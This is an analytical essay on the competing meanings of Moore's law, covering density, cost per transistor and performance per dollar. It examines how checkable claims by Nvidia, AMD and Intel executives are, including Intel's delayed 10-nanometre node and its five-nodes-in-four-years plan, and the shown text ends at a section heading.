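# Can outsiders check what chip executives say about Moore's law?

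## What Moore's law says and how a chip reaches the market

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is a tiny electronic switch, and an advanced processor has billions of them. The law is named after Gordon Moore, a chemist who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor in the 1960s and later co-founded Intel. It describes what one industry managed to do rather than what physics requires, and companies have also used it as a timetable. Chip executives regularly announce that it is dead or that it is alive, and anyone forecasting the cost of AI hardware has to decide how much to trust these announcements. That depends first on which version of Moore's law the speaker means, because several are in use.

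### Moore's two predictions

In 1965 integrated circuits were expensive, and their main customers were NASA and the American military. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, considered how many components (transistors, resistors, capacitors and diodes) it made economic sense to put on one chip. Adding components lowers the cost of each one by spreading the cost of the silicon and its package, but past a certain point so many chips have a fatal flaw that the cost per working component rises again. Moore estimated that this cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had roughly doubled each year, and he extrapolated it to about 1,000 components in 1970, each at a tenth of the 1965 cost, and 65,000 in 1975.

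Moore's original prediction was about cost. It concerned the number of components on a chip at which each one is cheapest, which is usually smaller than the largest number engineers can fit. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* reprints his later remark that "Moore's law is really about economics."

Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, reported that complexity had roughly doubled every year, and he broke the growth down by cause. Annual doubling since the first planar transistor of 1959 implied a 65,000-fold increase. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had made components about 32 times denser, which together account for a factor of 640. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", by which he mostly meant that engineers had stopped wasting space between components. But the newest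 chip on his graph, a memory device, wasted hardly any space. He thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four, and that growth would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. His figures for area and density fit that reasonably well, since a 640-fold gain over sixteen years is a doubling about every 21 months.

Intel soon dropped that kind of memory because it made too many errors. Processors kept to the two-year pace anyway, as the lithography specialist Chris Mack recounts in *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (IEEE Spectrum, 2015). A less noticed change between the two papers is that the 1975 graph counts components on the most complex chips of each year, whether or not they were the cheapest per component. Moore still expected costs to fall, but his graph no longer took cost into account.

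Moore attributed the popular version of his law, a doubling every eighteen months, to an Intel colleague, Dave House, who estimated that more transistors and faster transistors together would double computer *performance* in that time. Over a decade, doubling every two years multiplies a quantity by 32, and doubling every eighteen months multiplies it by about 100.

### From a design to a working chip

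Nvidia designs its processors but has them made by a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to its customers' designs. The largest foundry is TSMC, in Taiwan. LaPedus's *5 Takeaways From TSMC's Ecosystem Conference* compares a manufacturing process to a recipe. A process node, such as TSMC's N3 or N2, is one generation of that recipe.

To design for a node, a customer needs its process design kit, or PDK. The kit contains the design rules, such as how narrow a line may be and how close to its neighbour, and models of how the transistors behave electrically. *PDKs*, an article by Dagastine for the foundry GlobalFoundries, puts the size of a kit at up to hundreds of gigabytes and tens of thousands of files. Foundries usually share the kit under a confidentiality agreement. They share it before production because customers use it to check whether the node can meet their targets for speed,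 power and area. A chip designer therefore learns a good deal about a node before outsiders can buy a product made on it.

The customer then sends the finished design to the foundry as a file. The foundry prints many copies of it on a wafer, a silicon disc that is 300 millimetres across at the leading edge, and charges a wafer price for each disc it processes. Cutting up the wafer gives hundreds of small chips or a few dozen large ones. The yield is the share of these chips that work. According to Mack's IEEE Spectrum essay, it was around 20% in the 1970s and had reached 80 to 90% by 2015.

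Yield depends heavily on chip size. Suppose 60 fatal defects land at random on a wafer. If the wafer holds 600 small chips, about 57 of them will have at least one defect, and the yield is 90%. If it holds 75 chips of eight times the area, about 41 will have at least one, and the yield drops to 45%. The same effect produced Moore's cost minimum in 1965, and it still lowers the yield of very large processors, although designers can reduce it by building in spare circuits.

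### Four claims under one name

Moore once said that people used his name for almost anything in the industry that grows exponentially. Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* traces the phrase's spread from manufacturing cost to processor performance, the economics of computing and even social development. Four readings matter for hardware forecasts, and each can be true while another is false.

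One reading of Moore's law is about density, the number of transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's head of marketing wrote in the company's *Moore's Law is not Dead* in August 2019 that "Moore's Law is about density!" Philip Wong, then TSMC's head of research, repeated the claim at the Hot Chips conference that month. According to Cutress's live report, *Hot Chips 31 Keynote Day 2* (2019), Wong treated clock speed and energy efficiency as newer demands outside the law.

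Another is about the number of transistors per chip, or per package, the housing that connects one or more chips to the rest of the machine. That number can rise even if density stays the same, because a manufacturer can make a bigger chip or mount several side by side. The Chip Letter compares Intel's 8080 processor, at 20 square millimetres, with Apple's M1 Max, at 425. Moore allowed for the second method in 1965, when he wrote that it might prove cheaper to build large systems from smaller, separately packaged pieces.

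The version of Moore's law closest to the 1965 paper is about cost per transistor. Intel's *Press Kit* partly reflects this version, defining the law as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost". The industry analyst Dan Hutcheson (2025), in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, judges the law by cost per transistor. He defended the law for four decades but now calls it dead because the cost per area of wafer is rising faster than transistor density. He doesn't dispute that transistors are still shrinking.

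Most buyers of AI hardware care about computing per dollar. Stratechery's *China Chips and Moore's Law* (2023) calls the general expectation that computers get faster and cheaper "Moore's Precept" to distinguish it from the technical prediction. Moore did not predict a rate for this improvement in either of his papers.

An invented example shows how the claims differ. A foundry replaces a node with one that is 50% denser. The chip has an area of 100 square millimetres on both nodes, and 500 of the 600 chips on each wafer work.

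| | Older node | Newer node |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per mm² | 100 million | 150 million |
| Transistors per chip | 10 billion | 15 billion |
| Wafer price | $10,000 | $18,000 |
| Cost per working chip | $20 | $36 |
| Cost per billion transistors | $2.00 | $2.40 |

Density is up by half and each transistor costs 20% more. An executive who called Moore's law alive and a rival who called it dead could both be right, if the first meant density and the second meant cost. At equal yield, the cost per transistor falls only if the wafer price rises by a smaller factor than density does, so the break-even wafer price is $15,000. Poor early yield on a new node lowers that break-even price. With only 400 working chips from a $15,000 wafer, a billion transistors would cost $2.50.

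Now suppose the designers rearrange the newer chip so that it performs three times as many operations per second as the old one, perhaps by using shorter numbers in the arithmetic. The newer chip costs 1.8 times as much to make, so computing per dollar of manufacturing cost rises by two thirds, even though each transistor costs more. A company that stayed on the older node could put two chips in one package and have 20 billion transistors, more than the newer chip has, without any increase in density.

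For decades, manufacturers held the cost of a square centimetre of finished silicon roughly constant, so nearly every gain in density also lowered the cost per transistor. According to Mack's IEEE Spectrum essay, the cost of that square centimetre rose about 10% a year in the decade to 2015, while the area of a transistor shrank about 25% a year. Multiplying 1.10 by 0.75 gives 0.825, so the cost per transistor still fell quickly, by about 17% a year. Mack thought rising silicon costs might soon cancel out the savings from smaller transistors. Others held that this had already happened at the 28-nanometre node.

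### When smaller also meant faster

Shrinking a transistor used to improve nearly everything at once, according to a rule known as Dennard scaling. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974), Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues calculated the effect of dividing all of a transistor's dimensions, and its voltage, by the same factor κ. The current also falls by κ. Power is voltage times current, so each circuit uses κ² less power, and since it also occupies κ² less area, the power per square millimetre does not change. The circuit also switches κ times faster. With κ = 2, a chip of unchanged size could have four times the transistors, run them twice as fast and get no hotter. The team built test devices at κ = 5 that behaved much as the rule predicted, except that the smaller transistor did not shut off any more sharply as its voltage dropped. This exception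 eventually ended the scaling, because lowering the threshold voltage at which a transistor turns on exponentially increases the current that leaks through it when it is off. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, explained in 2005 that designers could no longer lower the threshold, and that supply voltages had hardly fallen since the 130-nanometre generation. The Chip Letter dates the end of Dennard scaling to around 2006. Chips have continued to gain transistors since then, but using them to increase speed now takes parallel processors and better designs, so a claim about density no longer implies much about performance.

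### Why "2 nanometres" is not a measurement

Node names are a poor way for outsiders to check progress because they have lost their original meaning, as the journalist Samuel K. Moore explains in *The Node Is Nonsense* (IEEE Spectrum, 2020). Through the 1970s and 1980s, a node's number matched two real dimensions that happened to be about equal: the length of the transistor's gate, which controls the current, and half the distance from one metal wire to the next. Each generation cut both by about 30%, which doubled density because 0.7 × 0.7 is about one half. In the mid-1990s, manufacturers began to shrink gates faster than wires. The 130-nanometre node had 70-nanometre gates. When Intel changed the shape of its transistors at the 22-nanometre node in 2011, the gates were 26 nanometres long, half the wire spacing was 40 nanometres, and the upright fins that carry the current were 8 nanometres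 wide, so none of these three dimensions matched the node's name.

Node names still kept shrinking by the old ratio. On the 2020 industry roadmap, a "5-nanometre" chip has gates 48 nanometres apart and wires 36 nanometres apart. Cutress reported that Wong told the Hot Chips audience node numbers had become like car model numbers. If the numbers in N3 and N2 were lengths, moving from N3 to N2 would multiply density by (3/2)², or 2.25. TSMC says logic density improves 1.2 times between N3E and N2P, which are versions of those nodes. The company also describes its 4-nanometre technology as an enhanced version of its 5-nanometre technology. In *Nanometer Nonsense*, Gwennap accused both leading foundries of letting customers advertise a 4-nanometre process when the chips used 5-nanometre technology.

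Paolo Gargini, who chairs the roadmap group, proposed replacing the name with three numbers: the distance between gates, the distance between wires, and the number of layers of transistors. Under this system, the "5-nanometre" chip would be labelled G48M36T1. This label is less misleading, but the industry has kept using the marketing names instead.

### What insiders can see

Much of the evidence about the next few years is in documents that outsiders can't read, such as process design kits (PDKs), wafer contracts and foundries' plans for unannounced nodes. Executives sometimes appeal to that evidence. TSMC's head of marketing, who had been at the company for nearly three months, wrote in his article on density that he had seen its roadmap and could safely promise many more years of shrinking. More recently, Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president at TSMC, told the journalist Anton Shilov in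 *TSMC SVP Kevin Zhang opens up on process technology development* that "based on what we see" the company can keep up its present rate of improvement beyond A14, a node due in 2028. He declined to name a specific innovation when asked what was behind A14's own gains.

Chip executives disagree about Moore's law. In September 2022 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said that it was dead, while Pat Gelsinger, then chief executive of Intel, called it "alive and well". Each had reason to know more about future chips than almost anyone outside the industry, but each also had products to sell. The question is whether outsiders can check such claims.

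## Nvidia's statements that Moore's law is dead

Jensen Huang ran Nvidia from its founding in 1993 until he resigned on 12 November 2026, according to Thompson's *Obituaries* (2026). In his last nine years there, he told audiences that Moore's law was dead, slowing or out of steam. He usually meant that a new process node no longer gave Nvidia much more performance for the same money. He was not saying that transistors had stopped shrinking, and the figures he gave in 2026 imply gains from transistors of roughly 15 to 25% a year.

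### From processor design to graphics card prices

Huang made the claim in 2017 at the Computex trade show in Taipei. Patterson's *Nvidia CEO Says Moore's Law Is Dead* (2017), in the trade paper EE Times, called him the first head of a major chip company to say what academics had been suggesting for some time. Huang's complaint then was about processor design. Designers had long used extra transistors to make processors faster, through bigger pipelines and speculative execution, in which a processor starts on work before it knows whether the program will need it. Huang told reporters and analysts that these techniques were falling behind an expected 50% annual increase in transistor density. He therefore assumed that density was still rising, and slightly faster than Moore's 1975 forecast of a doubling every two years, which is about 41% a year.

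The statement people usually quote is from September 2022, when Nvidia had just launched its RTX 40 series of graphics cards. GamesBeat's *Jensen Huang Q&A* reports that journalists on a video call asked why the cards cost as much as $1,600. Windows Central's *Nvidia CEO declares Moore's Law dead following high-priced RTX 4090 launch* reports that Huang replied to Gordon Ung of PC World that Moore's law was dead, and that its ability to deliver "twice the performance at the same cost" every year and a half was "completely over". He said that a 12-inch wafer had become "a ton more expensive" and that the idea that a chip gets cheaper over time was "a story of the past".

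These are journalists' transcriptions, and they don't match word for word. Windows Central quotes Huang as calling computing "a software answer problem". Slashdot's *'Moore's Law Is Dead,' Says Nvidia CEO* (2022) gives the phrase as "a software and chip problem", which makes more sense. The main sentences about performance and cost are the same in both.

HotHardware's editor asked Huang how much Nvidia had gained by moving from Samsung's 8N process to TSMC's 4N. In HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Declares Moore's Law Dead And Details GeForce RTX 40 Series* (2022), Huang put the gain at "probably about 15%" and said the cost had risen by more than that. He also described a curve of transistor density against cost that had always gone up until it "turned down" at around 7 nanometres. He attributed the higher cost to more expensive equipment and a process with so many steps that a chip now spent about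 four months in the factory, rather than to TSMC's profits.

### Which parts of the 2022 statement are checkable

The claim about wafers is the easiest to check. Contracts are confidential, but analysts publish estimates of wafer prices by node, and TSMC reports its revenue and the number of wafers it ships, which gives a rough average price. However, Huang did not say which wafers he was comparing. A customer pays more per wafer if the foundry raises its price on an existing node, or if the customer moves to a newer node where wafers cost more. Nvidia had moved to a newer node and changed foundries at the same time, so it could have paid much more per wafer even if neither Samsung nor TSMC had changed its prices.

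Outsiders can use launch prices and independent benchmarks to test whether performance at constant cost still doubles every eighteen months, as in Dave House's version of the law. At that pace, a new card should be about 2.5 times as fast as one that sold for the same price two years earlier. In the same session in which he said Moore's law was dead, Huang also said that Nvidia's new cards were "monumentally better" than the old ones at the same price. If he was right, his customers might still have been getting something like the old rate of improvement.

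Huang credited the improvement to Nvidia's designs instead of to Moore's law. He told HotHardware that the "giant lever" was AI, particularly DLSS, software that uses a neural network to fill in parts of the picture that the card has not calculated in the usual way. With DLSS 3, the network can supply seven out of every eight pixels. A reviewer who counts those pixels will measure a much larger gain than one who switches the feature off. Neither reviewer can measure how much faster the card would have been if Nvidia had changed only the manufacturing process, which is what Huang's claim was about.

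When Huang said that chips no longer get cheaper, he probably meant that each new generation of chips costs more than the last. Outsiders can estimate a chip's cost from its area, a guess at its yield and an estimated wafer price. Taken literally, as a statement about one chip design over its lifetime, the claim is doubtful. Yield tends to improve as a node matures, so each working chip costs less unless the foundry raises its prices enough to cancel the gain.

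Retail prices are a poor substitute for manufacturing costs because they include Nvidia's profit and depend on demand. TechSpot compared the GTX 780, which cost $649 in 2013, with the RTX 4080, which cost $1,199 in 2022. The price rose 85% before inflation, but outsiders can't tell from that how much more the second card cost to make. In a more extreme case, Huang said in his March 2026 keynote that the rental price of Nvidia's Ampere processors was going up six years after they first shipped. Demand for AI computing is a much better explanation for that increase than the cost of making a 2020 chip.

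"Moore's law is dead" and "monumentally better" are too vague to test on their own. The 15% gain sounds precise, but Huang did not say whether he meant speed, energy use or density. If he meant density, anyone could check it, since Nvidia publishes the transistor counts and areas of its large chips. If he meant speed at equal power for an otherwise identical design, only Nvidia and its foundries would have the data. The downward curve is the most useful part of what he told HotHardware. If it plots transistors per dollar, it implies that each transistor has become more expensive since about the 7-nanometre node, which outsiders can test using published densities and estimated wafer prices.

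### AMD's reply

AMD competes with Nvidia in graphics cards and AI processors and also buys its wafers from TSMC. In late 2022 its chief technology officer, Mark Papermaster, spoke to the Wells Fargo analyst Aaron Rakers at an investor conference, and the trade press took his remarks as a rebuttal. TechPowerUp's *AMD Still Believes in Moore's Law, Unlike NVIDIA* (5 December 2022) reported that AMD expected Moore's law to last another six to eight years, and TechSpot wrote that Papermaster had refuted Huang's claim.

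AMD's CTO said he could see exciting new transistor technology for about six to eight years, which was "as far as you can really plot these things out", according to The FPS Review's *AMD Thinks Moore's Law Still Has Six to Eight Years Left*. That was the limit of his forecast, and he did not predict that progress would end in 2028 or 2030. He added that the new transistors would be more expensive. HotHardware's *AMD's CTO Had Surprising Comments On The State Of Intel's Moore's Law* quotes him more fully as saying that density used to double every 18 to 24 months while a chip stayed in the same "cost band", and "that's not the case anymore."

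This is close to what Huang had said three months earlier. Both men thought that doubling at constant cost was over, and neither said that density had stopped rising. They also recommended similar remedies, since Papermaster wanted more accelerators (processors specialised for one kind of work), which are Nvidia's main business. They disagreed about whether the law was dead because Huang defined it by performance and cost, while Papermaster, at least in the headlines, considered it alive as long as new transistors were still coming.

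Huang and Papermaster may still differ on the facts after accounting for their different definitions. Suppose a new node doubles density and its wafers cost 40% more. The chip no longer fits its old cost band, as Papermaster said, but at equal yield each transistor is 30% cheaper. Huang's curve would turn down only if the wafer price more than doubled. Papermaster did not say whether the cost of a transistor was rising or only falling more slowly. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, came closer to answering in an interview quoted by TechPowerUp. She named transistor costs as a problem and said that each generation brought smaller gains in density and energy use, but she did not give a figure.

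### Faster than Moore's law

In January 2025, the morning after his opening keynote at the CES technology show, Huang told the news site TechCrunch that Nvidia's systems were improving "way faster than Moore's Law". Slashdot's *Nvidia's Huang Says His AI Chips Are Improving Faster Than Moore's Law* reports his claim of a thousandfold improvement in ten years, which he attributed to Nvidia's ability to change the chip, the system, the software libraries and the algorithms together.

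A thousandfold gain in ten years is a doubling every year, much faster than a doubling every two years. But Slashdot's summary compares it with a version of the law in which density doubles every year, as in Moore's 1965 paper, and Nvidia would only have matched that rate.

At Computex in May 2025, someone asked Huang whether progress in AI chips would slow. Zuhair, relying on a Taiwanese newspaper, reports in *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang Claims That Moore's Law Is Now Dead* that Huang said physical limits had made Moore's law ineffective and that Nvidia now got its gains elsewhere. Huang credited CoWoS, TSMC's method of mounting several chips close together in one package, and NVLink, Nvidia's technology for connecting many processors so that they work as one.

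The headline of that article says it is time for "the Huang Law". The phrase is a slogan for the quick improvement in Nvidia's products, and it is hard to use as a forecast because it has no settled quantity or rate. The thousandfold claim of 2025 was about chips, while a video in the March 2026 keynote claimed 40 million times more computing in ten years, starting from a single Nvidia computer of 2016 with eight processors. The video lists that computer at 170 teraflops (trillions of operations per second) and a new rack of 72 processors at 3.6 exaflops, about 21,000 times as much. To reach 40 million, Nvidia must have compared something larger than a rack, or something other than raw arithmetic.

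The 2026 statements are better evidence than the earlier ones because several have full transcripts and because Huang quantified what transistors contribute. In the January keynote, transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026), he said that Moore's law had "largely slowed". Nvidia's new Rubin processor had only 1.6 times as many transistors as its predecessor, Blackwell, yet five times the performance. In March, according to NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026), he said that the law had "run out of steam" and that transistors alone would have made Blackwell about 1.5 times as fast as its predecessor, Hopper. In Patel's *Jensen Huang*, a podcast interview from April, he said that Moore's law is "increasing by about 25% per year" and later that it is dead. He also put the transistors' contribution between Hopper and Blackwell at 75% over three years.

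| Huang's statement | Gain from transistors | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026, Blackwell to Rubin | 1.6 times as many | about 2 years | 26% |
| March 2026, Hopper to Blackwell | 1.5 times the performance | 3 years | 14% |
| April 2026, Hopper to Blackwell | 75%, measure not stated | 3 years | 21% |
| April 2026, Moore's law in general | 25%, measure not stated | 1 year | 25% |
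| Moore's 1975 forecast, for comparison | 2 times as many | 2 years | 41% |

Huang himself gave the periods for Hopper and Blackwell. For Rubin, he spoke as if the 1.6-fold gain were a limit on each year's progress, but he also said that Blackwell systems had been shipping for a year and a half and that Rubin would come later in 2026, so two years is a fairer interval. The figures are rough, and he gave two different ones for the same pair of products within about a month, but they all imply a rate well below Moore's and well above zero. At 25% a year, a quantity doubles in just over three years. At that rate, a forecaster who took "Moore's law is dead" to mean no further gains from manufacturing would be badly wrong.

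Huang set these figures beside much larger ones for Nvidia's whole systems. He said in March that Blackwell was 35 times better than Hopper, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis had since measured 50 times. But this is performance per watt for a rack of 72 connected processors running AI models, and his charts show that the gain depends on how quickly the system has to answer each user. Part of the gain comes from doing arithmetic with four-bit numbers, and part comes from software. In one of his examples, a software update took the same hardware from about 700 tokens (fragments of text) per second to nearly 5,000. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, reads the 50 as a gain on the same software task and not as a comparison of one chip with another, which seems right. Huang's contrast between 75% and a factor of 50 therefore compares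 different things, and because the larger number is per watt, it does not show how much computing a dollar buys.

He also changed his account of the law. In 2022 he described it as a doubling of performance at constant cost every year and a half, and in March 2026 as a doubling every couple of years. That same month he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that Moore's law had slowed "because Dennard scaling has slowed" (*Transcript for Jensen Huang*). This explanation fits a law about performance but not one about density, because density kept increasing after Dennard scaling ended. He made his last such statement as chief executive three weeks before he resigned. 每日经济新闻's *英伟达黄仁勋：人工智能正在推动人类历史上规模最为庞大的基础设施建设* (2026), a short Chinese news item from Nvidia's conference in Berlin, paraphrases him as saying that Moore's law had basically reached its end, and that companies therefore had to design everything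 together, from chips to algorithms.

### What the companies stood to gain

The most obvious motive for the claim is to justify higher prices. TechSpot noted that Huang had typically declared Moore's law dead when customers asked about the rising price of graphics cards, and in 2022 he made the claim in answer to that question. Higher manufacturing costs can be real and still explain only part of a price. In recent years Nvidia has had margins above 70%, which Thompson says it charged "because they could". At a 70% margin, a product that sells for $100 costs $30 to supply. If that cost rose by half, to $45, a 15% price increase would cover it. This margin is for the whole company during the AI boom, and its graphics cards may have earned less in 2022.

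AMD had a similar reason to talk about costs. Papermaster was addressing investors, who wanted to hear that progress would continue and that AMD had a plan for paying for it. TechSpot reports that he gave rising costs as a leading reason for AMD's move to chiplets, which are small chips that a manufacturer combines in one package. Besides improving yield, chiplets let a company use the newest node only for the parts that benefit most. The two rivals' agreement is some evidence that costs were rising, but it would be stronger evidence if one of them had wanted customers to believe the opposite.

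Nvidia also benefits when people think manufacturing matters less than design. Any company that can get capacity at TSMC can use its newest manufacturing process, and Nvidia's competitors do. Only Nvidia sells NVLink and CUDA, its programming software. In the April interview, Huang said that Google's AI processors were subject to the same slow Moore's law as everyone else's, and that only a company able to change its algorithms and hardware together could make tenfold leaps. According to Guo and Gil's (2026) summary, Huang argued on their podcast in January that the end of Moore's law makes the move to Nvidia's kind of computing inevitable, whether or not AI is a bubble.

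Huang also used the claim for a political purpose. When Patel argued that Chinese chipmakers would be stuck at 7 nanometres while American companies moved on to 1.6, Huang answered that Moore's law was dead and that architecture mattered more. If he is right, export controls hold China back less than their supporters think, and Nvidia has a better case for selling its chips there.

But sounding gloomy about computing as a whole would have hurt Nvidia, because its customers were spending huge sums on the assumption that each generation would be much better than the last. Huang promised them that the cost of a token would fall tenfold every year. From 2025 onwards, he described slow progress in transistors and fast progress in everything Nvidia added to them, which was the combination that best served his interests.

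Huang's incentives towards TSMC are harder to judge. A customer who says in public that a new process costs more than it is worth may be asking for a discount. Yet he defended TSMC's prices in the same answer, and Nvidia needed TSMC's goodwill. He told Patel that the two companies had no legal contract and relied on "rough justice", so he sometimes got a better deal and sometimes a worse one. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers had reached $279 billion by November 2026, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Commitments of that size gave Huang reason to choose his words about wafer prices carefully, but no public document shows whether his words ever affected what Nvidia paid.

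## Intel's forecasts that scaling would continue

The Intel executives who said that Moore's law was alive ran their own factories, unlike Jensen Huang, who said it was dead and bought his chips from other companies' factories. They could look up the number of defects on every test wafer. Even with access to confidential plans, they were often wrong about when Intel could make smaller transistors in quantity, though they were mostly right about how small the transistors would become. They stated their claims about cost in a form that nobody outside the company could check.

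### The promise of 10 nanometres

From 2007 Intel followed a schedule it called tick-tock, introducing a new manufacturing process one year and a new processor design the next. Its 14-nanometre process reached the market in 2014, so its 10-nanometre process was due in 2016. In July 2015 the chief executive, Brian Krzanich, postponed it to the second half of 2017, as Burt reported in *Intel Confirms Delay in 10nm Processors to 2017* (2015). On the earnings call that day, Krzanich said that Intel's pace was now closer to two and a half years than two. In the same passage he dismissed past predictions that Moore's law would die.

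Krzanich said lithography was getting harder and needed more "multi-pattern steps" (CDRinfo, 2015). Factories print circuits by shining light through a mask. The light in Intel's machines had too long a wavelength to print the finest lines in one pass, so Intel used several passes, each of which added cost and another chance of a defect. Krzanich still expected to return to tick-tock soon. He said customers cared as much about predictability as about having the newest process (SiliconANGLE, 2015).

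In January 2017 Krzanich took a laptop with a 10-nanometre processor, code-named Cannon Lake, on stage at the CES trade show. Fortune (2017) reported that he could have shown benchmarks but thought it best to bring a product. The laptop briefly played an Intel commercial before someone took it away. Krzanich said that Intel planned to ship the chips by the end of the year. A profitable process needs most of the chips on each wafer to work, but the demonstration needed only one working chip, so it gave no evidence about yield.

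Intel gave far more detail that March, at an event for journalists and analysts. Mistry (2017), in *10 nm technology leadership*, promised 100.8 million logic transistors per square millimetre, about 2.7 times the 37.5 million at 14 nanometres. His slides break down the gain. Designers assemble logic from standard blocks called cells. Shorter cells and more closely spaced gates would shrink a piece of logic to 0.68 × 0.78, or 0.53, of its old area, which is roughly a normal generation's progress. Placing electrical contacts directly above the working part of a transistor would cut the area by about another 10%, and leaving one inactive gate between neighbouring cells instead of two would cut it by about 20%. Multiplying 0.53 by 0.9 and 0.8 gives 0.38, close to Intel's figure of 0.37, which corresponds to the 2.7-fold gain in density.

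Intel needed an unusually large step because its steps were taking longer. Moore's 1975 forecast of a doubling every two years implies 2.8-fold growth in three, so a 2.7-fold gain three years after 14 nanometres would have nearly kept to it. If the same gain took five years, density would grow by only 22% a year and double every three and a half years.

The 2.7 figure also covered only logic. Another of Mistry's slides shows a whole processor, including its memory and input and output circuits, shrinking to 0.43 of its old area, a gain of 2.3 times.

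The density forecast itself proved accurate. Intel described the process at an engineering conference in December 2017, and MacSurfer's *IEDM 2017* (2017) reports the same figures: 100 million transistors per square millimetre, 54 nanometres between gates and 36 nanometres between wires. In 2018 the analysis firm TechInsights took a Cannon Lake chip apart and measured the density Intel had promised.

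### Cost charts without numbers

At the March 2017 event, Stacy Smith, who ran Intel's manufacturing and sales, said that the company's cost per transistor was falling slightly faster than in the past and that Moore's law was "alive and well". HotHardware's *Intel Details Cannonlake's Advanced 10nm FinFET Node* includes the quotation and also reports that Intel put its costs 30% below its rivals'.

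Mistry's slides support this with three charts running from the 45-nanometre node to a future 7-nanometre one. The first shows the cost of a square millimetre of silicon, the second the area of a transistor, and the third their product, the cost per transistor. This is the right calculation, but every value is an Intel estimate. The vertical axes are labelled only "log scale", with no numbers, so a reader could see a line going down but not how far it fell. EEJournal's *Intel's Semiconductor Secrets* (2017) pointed out that leaving off the scale worked in Intel's favour.

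The charts did not state a yield either. If a 10-nanometre wafer costs 50% more than a 14-nanometre one, but has 2.7 times the density and the same yield, each transistor costs 44% less. If the yield is instead 45% on the new node and 85% on the old one, each transistor costs about 5% more. Intel's cost forecast therefore depended on a yield forecast that it did not publish.

Smith repeated the claim in Beijing in September, saying that Intel's processes delivered a lower cost per transistor "with each generation", according to Design & Reuse's *Intel Technology and Manufacturing Day in China Showcases 10 nm Updates* (2017).

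### The second delay, and how Intel explained it

Seven months later, in April 2018, Intel (2018) announced that it was shipping 10-nanometre products in low volume and that volume production would move to 2019. In Intel's *INTC Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), Krzanich said that yields were improving more slowly than expected. He said Intel understood the problem and had worked out improvements, but that these would take time to put in place, and he conceded that advanced processes were "taking longer and costing more". According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 10nm Is Broken, Delayed Until 2019*, multi-patterning was causing too many defects for Intel to make the chips cost-effectively. If so, Smith's promise of cheaper transistors with each generation did not yet hold for 10-nanometre chips, which he had promoted in Beijing.

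Consumers could buy only one Cannon Lake processor, a laptop model with its graphics switched off. A different chip, Ice Lake, reached shops in late 2019. Intel (2019) called it the company's "first high-volume 10nm processor", effectively admitting that Cannon Lake had never been one. Volume production came about three years later than Intel's earlier pace implied, and about two years after the date Krzanich gave in 2015.

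Much of this looks like honest error. The mistake hurt Intel, which had to keep improving its 14-nanometre products while Samsung was making 10-nanometre chips for Qualcomm. HEXUS (2018) reports that Intel's chief financial officer admitted the company had "bit off a little too much in this case", which is consistent with the unusually ambitious density target. No public document shows that Krzanich or Smith knew in March 2017 that Intel could not meet the date.

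Intel's executives were also too optimistic, given what they had already said in public. In 2015 Krzanich had named multi-patterning as the main difficulty. Two years later Intel was relying on what it called the world's first process to use self-aligned quadruple patterning, which turns each printed line into four finer ones. Intel also added the two new space-saving features, yet kept the 2017 date. An engineer at another company could have seen that the plan needed several new techniques to work at once.

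The clearest case of selective wording is Mistry's last slide, which says that 10 nanometres was "on track to commence manufacturing" in the second half of 2017. A company can commence manufacturing with a few wafers. Most readers would have thought they could soon buy 10-nanometre computers, yet the low-volume shipments of 2018 arguably satisfied the statement. The cost charts are also selective, because Intel had the numbers and chose to show only the shape of the line.

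### Five nodes in four years

Pat Gelsinger became Intel's chief executive in February 2021. That July he published a timetable for five process nodes, Intel 7, Intel 4, Intel 3, 20A and 18A, which Intel promoted as "five nodes in four years". The "A" in the last two names stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre, but like the other names, they don't correspond to any measurement of the chip.

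Intel's count of nodes was generous. Intel 7 was a new name for an improved version of the 10-nanometre process, and it was almost ready when Gelsinger announced it. Intel 4 was the old 7-nanometre process. EEJournal had reported in 2017 that Intel was confident of delivering its next nodes at three-year intervals, which would have put 7 nanometres in about 2020. Intel 3 was a refinement of Intel 4, and 18A was a refinement of 20A.

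Intel 4 reached customers in December 2023 in Meteor Lake laptop processors. Intel used it for only one of the several chips in the package, and TSMC made most of the others. Intel 3 went into server processors from June 2024. Intel dropped 20A that September, before any product had used it, and said it was moving the engineers to 18A. TSMC largely made the desktop processor that Intel had planned for 20A.

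By then Intel was promising that 18A would be ready for manufacturing in the second half of 2024. As with the 10-nanometre slide, "ready" did not mean that anyone could buy a product. In July 2025, Intel said that its teams were focused on launching Panther Lake, a laptop processor made on 18A, by the end of that year (*INTC Q2 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025). It met that target. Lip-Bu Tan, who had replaced Gelsinger, and his finance chief, Dave Zinsner, reported in their January 2026 remarks that Intel had committed to one version of the processor by the end of 2025 and delivered three (*CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments*, 2026).

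| Process | Promise | Date of promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nm | First product in second half of 2017 | July 2015 | Low volume by April 2018, high volume in 2019 |
| Intel 7 | Products in 2021 | July 2021 | Late 2021 |
| Intel 4 | Ready in second half of 2022, products in 2023 | July 2021 | First product in December 2023 |
| Intel 3 | Ready in second half of 2023 | July 2021 | First product in June 2024 |
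| 20A | Production in 2024 | July 2021 | Dropped in September 2024, no products |
| 18A | Ready in second half of 2024 | February 2022 | First products at end of 2025, full volume ramp by April 2026 |
| 14A | Early production in second half of 2027, high volume in 2028 | July 2026 | Design kit at version 0.9 in October 2026 |

Judged by products for sale, Intel delivered four of the five nodes in about four and a half years, and the other never appeared. That is much better than its record with 10 nanometres, even though the first of the five was nearly finished at the start.

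### 18A in production

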